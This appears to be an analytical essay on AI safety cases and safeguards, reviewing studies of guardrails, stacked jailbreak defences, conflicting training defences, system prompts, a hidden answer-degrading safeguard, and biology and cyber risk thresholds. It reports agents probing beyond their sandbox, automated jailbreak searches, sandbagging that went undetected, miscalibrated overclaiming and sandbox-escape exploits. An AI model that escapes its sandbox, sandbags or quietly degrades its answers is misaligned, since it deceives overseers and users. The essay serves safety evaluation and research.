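In Anthropic's behavioural audit, some tasks that were impossible inside the agent's sandbox similarly led the model to try to reach resources outside it. All of these attempts failed, and Mythos 5.1 made them about as often as Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the audit's blind spots because it has tested only some of the relevant situations.

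Withholding a tool can make an ordinary task impossible. An agent that can't look up a missing file on the web has to give up or find another way to get it. A more restricted configuration may therefore give an agent more reasons to test its boundaries. This could plausibly raise risk, but neither the monitoring nor the audit shows that it did, because neither compared the same tasks with and without a safeguard.

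A direct test is more reassuring. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents received safety feedback on their plans and could revise them. The complete guardrail reduced unsafe tool executions from 10.6% to 7.1%, with 1,600 runs in each condition. None of the 31 revisions replaced one unsafe tool call with another, but that is too few revisions to rule out an uncommon problem. Even if 9% of revisions led to another unsafe call, a sample of 31 would contain none about 5% of the time.

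#### Warnings compared with enforced checks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three levels of protection in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Their guardrail uses a model to predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. In the first setting, the agent had no predictions. In the second, it could request a prediction and ignore the result. In the third, the guardrail blocked actions with bad predicted consequences and checked each revised action.

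The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for keeping within permitted tools, resources and information flows in digital office tasks. A higher score means safer behavior.

| Agent's model | No prediction | Optional warning | Enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

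The enforced check raised the score for all four models. The optional warning lowered it for Qwen and GLM, so for those two the agent with warnings scored worst of the three. A developer that had tested only the unguarded agent would have picked the wrong bounding case. However, the differences are small and the results table has no error margins, so the two declines could be noise.

False reassurance may be one reason for a decline. In a run that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent received a prediction of zero risk and went ahead without checking further. Even when agents reacted to warnings, they often didn't act more safely. Across the four models, consultation frequently changed the next action but improved safety in at most 20% of the cases the researchers counted.

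The results were less favourable in simulated household tasks, where the enforced check reduced the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe for three of the four models, for example from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM. A lower share doesn't necessarily mean more unsafe behaviour, because the share also excludes runs that the agent failed to finish or whose safety remained unresolved. The office safety score, by contrast, can rise when an agent gets less done, because the agent has fewer chances to break a rule. This happened when the researchers reversed the meaning of the predictions for Qwen, which raised its safety score to 90.1 and lowered task completion to 13.7.

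Stopping isn't always the safest response for an agent. A car that halts in a fast lane is in more danger than one that slows down and pulls over. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) reports that in simulated driving, online shopping and assistance tasks, guardrails trained to correct unsafe actions were safer and more effective than guardrails that only flagged and blocked them. The fixed refusal that makes a chat filter monotone may be harmful in the middle of a physical or financial operation.

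### Several safeguards in one stack

Developers usually combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. The seven were a filter for improbable wording, a check for unusual tokens, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, two probes that read the main model's internal activity, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and an aggregator. The aggregator runs several slightly altered copies of each prompt and returns an answer from the majority.

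For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated attack searched for wording that would get an answer despite the safeguard in place. The researchers repeated the search three times.

#### Weaker protection than expected

On Vicuna, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. The guard model alone reduced this to 3% and the aggregator alone to 65%, while the other five safeguards made no clear difference. The guard model did much worse against a second kind of attack, in which another language model rewrote the request. It reduced that attack's success rate only from 22% to 19%, even though the attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts as the first.

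Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked whole stacks and compared the results with a prediction based on the separate tests. Under that prediction, a request succeeds against a stack only if it had succeeded against each safeguard in the stack separately.

| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted attack success | Actual attack success | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
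| Wording filter and token check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token check and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

In every stack without the guard model, more attacks succeeded than predicted. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-layer stack reduced attack success from 74% to 57%, but its measured improvement over its best member was less than half the predicted improvement.

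Two of the pairs have slightly higher success rates than the undefended model. Each search against a safeguard started from the prompts that had already worked on the undefended model and then continued, so the defended deployments faced a longer search. The higher rates therefore aren't evidence that the pairs helped the attacker.

Part of the shortfall comes from interactions between safeguards. The refusal prompt and the aggregator change how the main model answers, which simple filters can't do. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard refused on its own.

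A natural explanation for weak stacks is that the safeguards share a blind spot. If two filters each miss 20% of attacks independently, together they miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.6 between their failures they miss

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 13.6%.

The pair is still better than either filter alone, so correlation reduces the benefit without making the second filter harmful.

To test whether particular safeguards fail together, the researchers first measured a baseline by running the same attack repeatedly on the undefended model. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The largest excess over the baseline was 0.026, far smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests,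 but the researchers found no evidence that any particular combination was responsible.

These results matter most for a safety case that relies on the safeguards, as Fable's must for known biological weapons. They don't undermine a dominance argument from an unguarded variant that is already safe, because a safeguard that does nothing leaves the risk unchanged. The study covers only single exchanges with small, older models, so its percentages are weak evidence about the safeguards around current models.

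#### Possible increases in risk

In the same study, the clearest hint of an increase in risk comes from the aggregator on Llama-2. When the attack searched for prompts separately against each deployment, it succeeded 15% of the time on the undefended model and 50% of the time with the aggregator. Most of the difference arose because the search against the aggregator found better prompts. When used on the undefended model, those prompts succeeded 42% of the time.

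On those identical prompts, attack success was 53% with the aggregator and 42% without it. Twenty-three requests succeeded only with the aggregator and 12 only without it, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.09). On the prompts from the undefended search, the rates were almost equal, at 17% with the aggregator and 15% without it. On Vicuna, the aggregator clearly helped.

The aggregator works when small changes to a prompt disrupt the attack, so that most altered copies produce a refusal. A plausible explanation for the increase is that the changes disrupt the model's refusals instead, so most copies produce harmful answers and the majority vote selects one of them. The same safeguard could therefore reduce risk on one model and increase it on another.

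The 42% figure also shows a problem with testing the least-restricted variant. A tester who attacked only the undefended Llama-2 would have reported a 15% success rate, although prompts found by a different search succeeded much more often against it. The measurement premise fails here, and the tester would have discovered this by replaying the best prompts from every guarded configuration on the unguarded one.

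Safeguards can also disable one another through ordinary software faults. Bhowmik combined four defences against false information in an agent's memory by wrapping each around the next. One of them, a reranker that removes untrustworthy memories before the agent answers, needed direct access to the memory store. The wrapping cut off that access, so the reranker failed on every question. The failure crashed the program, so Bhowmik noticed and fixed it before the reported runs.

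If this fault were silent, every defence would be listed as on while one did nothing. Bhowmik's earlier code had a related fault. It treated a memory or message as safe if a defence's call to its model kept failing. In one run, 2 of the reranker's 320 checks passed for this reason.

Bhowmik tested only harmless conversations, so the study doesn't measure any increase in successful attacks. In principle, though, adding a weak defence that disables a strong one makes the deployment less safe than it was with the strong one alone, but not necessarily less safe than it would be with no defences. The fault is therefore a bigger problem for developers who use a partly guarded configuration as their bounding case than for those who test with every defence off.

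Bhowmik's corrected code detects such faults by stopping when a check fails and by comparing the number of verdicts in the logs with the number expected. Each defence must return exactly one verdict for every message or memory it examines.

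## Safeguards that change how the model itself behaves

Training, steering and system prompts change what the model writes, whereas a filter can only pass or block it. These safeguards can therefore create new behaviour as well as remove existing behaviour, so they may lower one risk and raise another. No mathematical result like the one for a final filter rules this out.

### Blocking answers and changing answers

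Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model gives answer *y* to request *x*, and *p*′(*y* | *x*) the same probability after the developer adds a safeguard. In a single exchange, a filter that replaces blocked answers with a fixed refusal satisfies

*p*′(*y* | *x*) ≤ *p*(*y* | *x*)

for every answer *y* other than the refusal, which is why it can't increase misuse.

Training doesn't have to satisfy this inequality. It makes some answers rarer and therefore others more common. A filter moves all the lost probability to the refusal, but training can move some of it to harmful answers that used to be rare.

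Training can also affect responses to requests that the developer didn't have in mind. A filter leaves unflagged requests alone, but training changes weights that the model uses for every request. Teaching the model to refuse questions about poisons may change how it answers questions about medicines, and possibly how it behaves as an agent.

Steering works on activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The developer finds a direction *u* among these numbers that goes with some behaviour, such as refusing, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

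*h* ← *h* + α*u*.

Here *h* denotes the activations at one layer of the model, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. The weights stay the same, but every later layer computes from the altered activations, so steering can have side effects, just as training can.

A system prompt changes the model's input, so adding safety instructions *s* changes the probability of answer *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*) to *p*(*y* | *s*, *x*). This can make a harmful answer more or less likely. Some prompts make a model behave worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low.

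### Defences that weaken one another

Earlier research showed that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether this also happens when the further training is itself a defence. They tested six defences, two for each of three risks.

| Defence | Target risk | How it changes the model |
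|---|---|---|
| DPO (direct preference optimisation) | Safety | Trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones |
| CAT (continuous adversarial training) | Safety | Trains the model to stay safe when small changes disturb its numerical input |
| NPO (negative preference optimisation) | Privacy | Makes the text that the model should forget less likely |
| RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) | Privacy | Pushes activations towards a random target when the model reads that text |
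| Unbias | Fairness | Makes the model unlearn stereotyped associations |
| TV (task-vector editing) | Fairness | Trains a deliberately biased copy and subtracts the change in its weights |

The researchers used a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 and 8 billion weights. They first trained every model on questions and answers about invented authors, to give the privacy defences something to remove. These trained models were the starting point for all later comparisons.

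Safety risk was the share of 404 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, according to an automated judge. The privacy score measured how well the model could still predict the answers about the invented authors. The fairness score measured how far the model favoured either stereotyped sentences or their opposites.

Each test applied one defence and then another that targeted a different risk. Six choices for the first defence and four for the second give 24 ordered pairs per model, or 144 in all.

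#### The regression measure

Let *S*₀, *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the scores for the risk that the first defence targets, measured in the starting model, after the first defence and after both. The relative regression rate is

RRR = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) / (*S*₀ − *S*₁).

The RRR is the amount of improvement that the second defence undid, divided by the improvement that the first defence achieved. An RRR of 0 means the earlier protection is intact, 1 means it is gone, and a negative value means the second defence strengthened it.

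On the smaller Gemma model, for example, DPO reduced the share of harmful answers from 56.85% to 40.51%. NPO then raised it to 51.90%. The RRR is 11.39/16.34 = 0.697, so the privacy defence undid about 70% of the safety defence's reduction in harmful answers.

#### How often defences conflicted

Meng and colleagues call it a defence conflict when the second defence lowers its own target risk but raises the risk that the first had lowered. They found conflicts in 57 of the 144 pairs. A fairness defence came first in 30 of these, a safety defence in 18 and a privacy defence in 9.

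In 26 of the 57 conflicts, the second defence undid less than a tenth of the earlier gain, and in ten it undid more than half. Seven of those ten came from applying CAT after a fairness defence. CAT weakened both fairness defences on all six models, which is the most consistent conflict in the study. It used a learning rate at least ten times that of any other defence, so the damage may come from larger changes to the weights rather than anything specific to safety training.

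In the other 87 pairs, the earlier protection stayed the same or improved, sometimes by a lot. On the larger Qwen model, DPO reduced harmful answers from 68% to 55%, and then adding the fairness defence TV reduced them to 19%.

#### The same pair on two models

The effect of a pair can depend on the model. The next table gives the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from each of the two Gemma models.

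| Defences applied | Smaller Gemma | Larger Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 66% |
| DPO | 41% | 27% |
| NPO | 81% | 52% |
| DPO, then NPO | 52% | 14% |
| NPO, then DPO | 61% | 38% |

On the larger model, every added defence lowered the share of harmful answers, regardless of the order, so the starting model was the worst of the five versions and would have been a valid bounding case. On the smaller model, adding NPO raised the share both times, and two of the trained versions gave more harmful answers than the starting model. With a limit of 60%, a developer who tested only the starting model would have certified all five versions, although two of them exceed the limit.

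The RRR doesn't reveal this failure because it tracks only the risk that the first defence targets. None of the 144 values exceeds 1, so no second defence pushed that risk above its starting level. A dominance argument also requires knowing how the first defence affected the other risks. In the study's full scores, a single privacy or fairness defence raised the share of harmful answers above the starting level in 9 of 24 cases, including all four on the smaller Gemma. Five of the nine increases were smaller than five percentage points.

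By contrast, each defence, when used alone, lowered the risk it targeted on every model (36 of 36 cases). The study therefore gives some support to monotonicity for the hazard a safeguard targets, but not for other hazards.

The last two rows also show a problem with ordering configurations by their sets of safeguards. Both versions have DPO and NPO, so the definition by safeguards treats them as equally restricted, but their results on the smaller Gemma differ by nine percentage points. When safeguards come from training, the configuration's description has to include the order of the training steps.

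#### How far the results apply

Meng and colleagues trained each pair only once. Another run with the same settings might turn a conflict into an improvement, so they present the 57 as a description of these runs, not as an estimate of how often conflicts occur. Sampling 404 prompts adds more uncertainty. A share near 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the smaller Gemma's increase from 57% to 61% could be chance. The increase from 57% to 81% is much too large to come from prompt sampling, though training the model again might give a different figure.

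The choice of prompts makes it harder to find increases in harmful answers over the starting model. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of the six starting models had answered it harmfully, which tends to make the starting models look worse than they would on fresh prompts.

The study's models are small and date from 2024, and a large developer may train for several goals at once instead of adding defences one after another. The study also provides no direct evidence on two safeguards that target the same hazard, such as refusal training and a cyber filter. Its results are most relevant to a developer who retrains a released model to fix one problem and assumes that the model's other safety evidence still applies.

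A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain the conflicts. Most of the models scored within a few percentage points of their starting level on a standard knowledge test. For instance, the smaller Gemma scored 56.05% after DPO and NPO, down from 56.44%.

#### A possible cause and a partial remedy

To look for a cause, the researchers examined the activations in 11 selected cases. For each risk, they identified directions among the activations that influence the risky behaviour. Let *a* be the distance that the first defence moved the activations along such a direction for a given input, and *b* the distance that the second defence moved them. The researchers calculated

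Σ*ab* / Σ*a*²,

where the sums run over the test inputs and, in all but one case, the layers that support both defences. A negative value means that, overall, the second defence pushed back against the change that the first had made.

The value was negative in all eight cases where the earlier protection weakened and positive in the three where it didn't. Its size poorly predicted how much protection was lost. The smaller Gemma lost 70% of its DPO gain with a value of −0.05, whereas the smaller Llama lost 23% with a value of −1.79. The cases were too few and too deliberately chosen to show that this mechanism explains conflicts in general.

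Meng and colleagues then penalised the second defence during training whenever it pushed back along those directions. In the six conflicts they tried, the RRR fell to zero or below, and the second defence kept at least 96.9% of its effect. Developers may be able to prevent some conflicts this way, but only with protections they have measured and decided to preserve.

### When the supposed worst case is too mild

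A dominance argument can also fail because the test variant is less dangerous than the models whose risk it should bound. For example, a helpful-only model lacks refusal training, but it may also lack some useful abilities or use others badly.

In the biology tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed, and it also judged its own work poorly. It gave optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, figures that turned out to be guesses, and exaggerated claims about what a design could do.

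Anthropic saw some of these calibration faults in Mythos 5.1 generally, but it warns that they "may be more pronounced" in the helpful-only version its experts used. This matters because poor technical calibration is one of Anthropic's reasons for judging that the model can't replace rare experts. If the final model makes fewer of these mistakes, the experts tested a weaker assistant than the one Anthropic released.

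Whether this breaks the bound depends partly on how many attempts an attacker makes. Suppose a helpful-only model answers 98% of harmful requests, but half of its answers contain a serious error. The final model answers only 20% of those requests but gets 80% of its answers right.

| Attacker's approach | Correct help from the helpful-only model | Correct help from the final model |
|---|---|---|
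| Asks once | 49% | 16% |
| Rephrases until the model answers, then acts on the first answer | 50% | 80% |

The helpful-only model is the worse case for someone who asks once but not for someone who keeps trying, since repeated attempts can overcome a refusal. Repetition doesn't help an attacker who can't tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Similarly, Anthropic's reviewers observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who didn't tended to carry them forward.

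Anthropic replies that its conclusions stand. It had seen similar behaviour in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5. The reply is plausible for the refusals, since they affected only a small fraction of tasks and the testers also used other evidence, including automated tests of the final weights. The reply is less complete for the calibration faults, because Anthropic says that these may differ between the versions and that it is still looking for remedies.

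The expert ratings vary too much to reveal a modest difference. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 on the same 0-to-4 scale. A panel that disagrees this much would probably miss a half-point improvement between the snapshot and the final model.

A developer can learn more by having people test the model both with and without its harmlessness training. Anthropic arranges this with some of its outside evaluators.

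### Safety instructions in a system prompt

Anthropic adds a system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer site, and the measured effects of this safeguard mostly fit the restriction order. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without a nearly final version of the prompt. Both settings used the same weights and lacked the extra classifiers that run in production, so the comparison comes close to isolating the prompt's effect.

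The main test used single requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Some requests were harmful, and others touched on sensitive subjects but deserved an answer. Anthropic ran the same test on three other models, each with its own claude.ai setting.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, no prompt | Harmless responses to harmful requests, claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests, no prompt | Refusals of harmless requests, claude.ai |
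|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

All four models gave fewer harmful responses on claude.ai than without a prompt. For Fable 5.1, the share fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. For these requests, the model without a prompt would have been a valid bounding case for the model on claude.ai. All four also refused more harmless requests on claude.ai, so claude.ai is the worse case if the hazard is that a user doesn't get help they need.

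The system prompt seems to help partly by changing how the model finishes an answer. Without it, Fable 5.1 sometimes refused the explicit request but then added related practical detail. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately graded such answers strictly, even when they discouraged drug use. It reports that the system prompt substantially reduces this behavior.

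Results varied more in longer conversations. In these tests, another model played a user who gradually steered the conversation towards harm, and graders checked whether Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout.

| Subject | Appropriate conversations, no prompt | Appropriate conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
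| Election integrity | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The improvements for self-harm and child safety are larger than the error margins. The two-point decline for election integrity is well within them, so it isn't evidence that the prompt made the model worse, but it also gives no sign of a benefit.

Anthropic wrote part of the prompt to address weaknesses its reviewers had found. Before launch, for example, it added language to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective, which partly solved the problem. The improvement may therefore be larger on the kinds of conversation reviewers examined than on others. The result also depends on the wording, so a developer who edits the prompt can't assume it still applies.

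### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of its safeguards changed the model's behaviour without notifying the user. It covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original system card passage, in which Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would limit Fable's usefulness through methods such as changing the prompt, steering, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. Anthropic also wrote that Fable would not hand these requests to another model.

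Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It expected little change in behaviour apart from the intended loss of usefulness. Researchers and developers objected strongly, because they couldn't tell whether a weak answer was the best the model could produce.

The company reversed the decision within two days. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it apologised on June 10 and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. The next day, the company revised the system card to say that flagged requests would go to an Opus model and the user would see a notice. The revised card (Anthropic, 2026) adds that for software developers who use the model directly, flagged requests are blocked by default, but they can choose the fallback instead. The policy change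 therefore produced at least two new configurations.

#### Effects on existing evidence

Tests of the underlying model without the safeguard remained valid because its weights had not changed, but the developer's reason for applying them to Fable was different. Before June 11, the developer needed evidence for the dominance argument that the hidden alterations didn't make the model's behaviour worse. Afterwards, it needed evidence about the Opus model and about what happens when that model takes over a conversation.

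In its revisions, Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard because it was "no longer relevant". It kept the passages on how the model had responded to that safeguard in welfare tests but marked them as describing the earlier configuration, so readers can still use those results.

The hidden version also weakened Anthropic's argument that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have similar alignment because they share an underlying model. The argument is less secure for requests where the developer steers the activations, and if fine-tuning changes or adds weights, the two no longer strictly share a model. The card listed steering and fine-tuning as possible methods but didn't specify which one applied to a given request.

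The small share of traffic limits the possible harm but may not make it negligible. Suppose 0.03% of sessions, or 3 in every 10,000, use an altered model. If the main model causes 2 incidents per 10,000 sessions and every altered session ends in an incident, the total is about 5, which would exceed a limit of 3. This is an extreme assumption, but the developer needs evidence about the altered model to rule it out.

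A single customer could also notice a much larger effect than the average. If 0.1% of organisations produced all the affected requests and had average amounts of traffic, the safeguard would have altered about 30% of their requests. A safety claim about Fable's users as a whole would be weak evidence of how the model behaves for those organisations.

Hidden alterations also make new evidence harder to interpret. An outside tester who gave Fable 5 an AI-development task before the change might have received a weakened answer without knowing it. A low score could then have meant either that the model lacked the ability or that the safeguard had weakened its answer. Ordinary users couldn't tell either, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that they therefore couldn't report false alarms.

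The same essay suggests that making the safeguard visible probably made attacks easier, because some automated methods improve a prompt by checking whether each attempt triggers a classifier, and a visible fallback shows when one does. Goldman reports that Anthropic told Fortune that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers. More false alarms would send more harmless sessions to the older model, so the 0.03% estimate couldn't simply carry over to the new safeguard.

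## Which safety claims carry over from the least-restricted variant

A dominance argument from Claude Mythos 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.1 works best for claims that the model is unable to do something dangerous. It can't support a safety claim about a hazard that the unguarded model already poses. The direction of the inference is uncertain for the model's own misconduct and reversed for harm caused by withholding help.

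Anthropic doesn't state a dominance argument in the system card. Its main judgements about weapons concern Mythos, and it doesn't explain how they carry over to Fable, so the table reconstructs what carrying them over would require.

| Claim about Fable 5.1 | Does a dominance argument from the unguarded model support it? |
|---|---|
| It can't replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon | Yes, if the tests drew out the model's full ability |
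| It gives no dangerous help with known weapons | No, because Anthropic treats the unguarded model as over the threshold |
| It gives no more help with cyberattacks than Claude Opus 4.8 | No, because the claim depends on Fable's classifiers |
| It rarely takes harmful actions that nobody asked for | Uncertain, because a fallback can raise or lower the risk |
| It rarely withholds legitimate help | No, because safeguards tend to raise this risk |

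### Novel chemical and biological weapons

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it. This is an inability claim, meaning that the model's abilities are too limited to cause the harm, regardless of its safeguards.

The order and monotonicity premises nearly hold here. Fable has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and more biology safeguards, and blocking a request can only reduce the help a user gets. The main exception is the fallback, because Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests and a user could combine its answers with Fable's. Opus 5 therefore has to be below the threshold too. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable than Opus 5 overall, although Opus 5 did slightly better on two versions of a task about whether modified virus shells would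 assemble. Opus 5 is on general release, so the fallback gives an attacker little they couldn't get by using Opus 5 directly, as long as its own safeguards stay on.

Tools are another possible exception. The expert testers used the model with web search and research tools. A customer who connects Fable to specialised design software gives it an ability that the tested configuration lacked.

The context premise is weaker because a well-resourced team could work for months, while Anthropic's team exercise lasted 16 hours and a test of RNA design gave the model two hours of tool use. Anthropic acknowledges that time-limited tests may miss general improvements that make biological research more productive.

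The evidence for the measurement premise is mixed. Biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Testers also found that the model rarely had new ideas and built on users' weak plans instead of challenging them.

Other results suggest that the model can make up for missing expertise. In the team exercise, five biologists, two of whom specialised in plant disease, worked with AI specialists on a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the teams with a plant-disease specialist from those without, and the best team without one beat one of the teams with one on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic replies that the plant-disease specialists kept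 a modest edge because they noticed technical details, such as a conflict between resistance genes that the model had missed.

Anthropic holds its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty", partly because the helpful-only snapshot may have underperformed. A model could also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, could do this undetected in adversarial tests. Anthropic found no sign of sandbagging in 800 transcripts from its tests on known weapons and cyberattacks, but none of those transcripts came from the novel-weapons tests that support this inability claim.

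These doubts are mostly about the judgement that Mythos is below the threshold. If it is, Fable very probably is too. Anthropic doesn't rely on the judgement about Mythos alone. It also gives Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 broader biology safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5.

### Known weapons and the case for safeguards

The threshold for known weapons, CB-1, concerns significant help for people with basic technical training. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. It did poorly on a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders, meeting all the criteria for one of ten pathogens.

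Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model crosses CB-1, so it cautiously assumes that it does. The dominance argument can't be made without the measurement premise.

The safety case therefore has to depend on safeguards. Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, a reward programme for people who report jailbreaks, rapid responses to new jailbreaks, controls on who gets an exemption, and protection against theft of the weights. It considers the remaining risk low but not negligible.

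Fable and Mythos need different safety evidence. Fable's safety case depends heavily on its biology classifiers. Vetted biologists use Mythos with some of those safeguards relaxed, so the safety case for their use depends more on the vetting. Protection against theft matters for both products, because a thief could run the weights elsewhere without any of the external filters.

#### A safety case based on the strength of the safeguards

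The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helped develop a template for such a case. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, begins with a hypothetical developer whose testers attack the safeguards and estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer enters this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort would discourage real misuse. The uplift model also requires evidence about the AI model's dangerous abilities and about who might misuse them.

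An invented example shows how the calculation could work. Suppose 100 people a year would seek a model's help with an attack, and evading the safeguards is so laborious that only 5 persist. If the model's help raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 3%, the model adds

5 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.1

expected successful attacks a year. If someone then publishes an easy jailbreak and 50 people persist, the model adds 1. The weights and the classifiers are the same as before, but the risk is ten times higher.

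The developer therefore has to keep measuring the risk after release, for example through repeated testing or rewards for reported jailbreaks. If the estimate rises too far, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* contrasts this approach with inability safety cases, in which a developer argues that the risk is acceptable even without safeguards. If Anthropic loosened Fable's biology classifiers, its CB-2 judgement could still hold because the unguarded model would be the same, but its CB-1 case would need new evidence because evading the classifiers might take less effort.

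AISI also suggests testing safeguards separately and then combining the results, since testing them all at once is often impractical. The combining step needs its own evidence, because in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments several combinations of safeguards stopped fewer attacks than the separate tests had predicted.

### Cyberattacks

Anthropic makes two judgements about cyberattacks, and they need different arguments. It places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two risk tiers, which covers models that give meaningful help with known techniques but still depend on people for large operations. A model in the higher tier could run complete operations by itself and develop new offensive techniques.

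The claim that Mythos 5.1 is below the higher tier is an inability claim, and it carries over to Fable much as the CB-2 judgement does. Adding classifiers and an older model is unlikely to make Fable more capable of independent attacks than Mythos. However, Anthropic says the model is getting closer to the higher tier. In a test based on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5.

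Anthropic also claims that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently routed Fable's cyber tests to Opus. Anthropic therefore published no capability scores for Fable. Mythos's high scores can't support this claim of equivalence between Fable and Opus.

#### When the equivalence holds

Suppose the main model succeeds at 98% of some set of attack tasks and the fallback model at 20%. If the classifiers miss a share *m* of the requests, the deployment's success rate is

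0.98*m* + 0.20(1 − *m*).

The rate is 20% if the classifiers miss nothing and about 24% if they miss 5%. But an attacker who finds wording that the classifiers always miss gets a rate of 98%. A low average miss rate therefore doesn't establish equivalence against someone who searches for such wording.

Capability tests are weak evidence about such an attacker because their tasks are openly offensive and so easy to flag. Outside attacks on Fable 5.1 are more informative. The testing company 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan, another testing company, got useful answers to 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Trajectory Labs needed a second model for the critical steps. Together, these tests suggest evasion is difficult, which supports the equivalence claim but doesn't prove it.

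Fable also gives some cyber help that the classifiers are designed to allow. Any user can ask it to search source code for vulnerabilities, and the newest model does that work instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic allows this because it thinks the ability helps defenders more than attackers. The equivalence therefore applies only to tasks that the classifiers flag.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. Under its policy, a model reaches this level if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

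According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a version with 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, where it used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra escaped a protected browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

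OpenAI reports that these benchmark results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the default public configuration. Daybreak Blue, the tier for approved defenders, still has some safeguards. If monotonicity holds, meaning that removing safeguards never lowers risk, any limit exceeded by a partly restricted configuration like this one is also exceeded by every less restricted configuration.

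OpenAI therefore had to base its release decision on safeguards. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitoring across conversations and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky. It concluded that these safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. AISI's misuse template is meant for this kind of claim.

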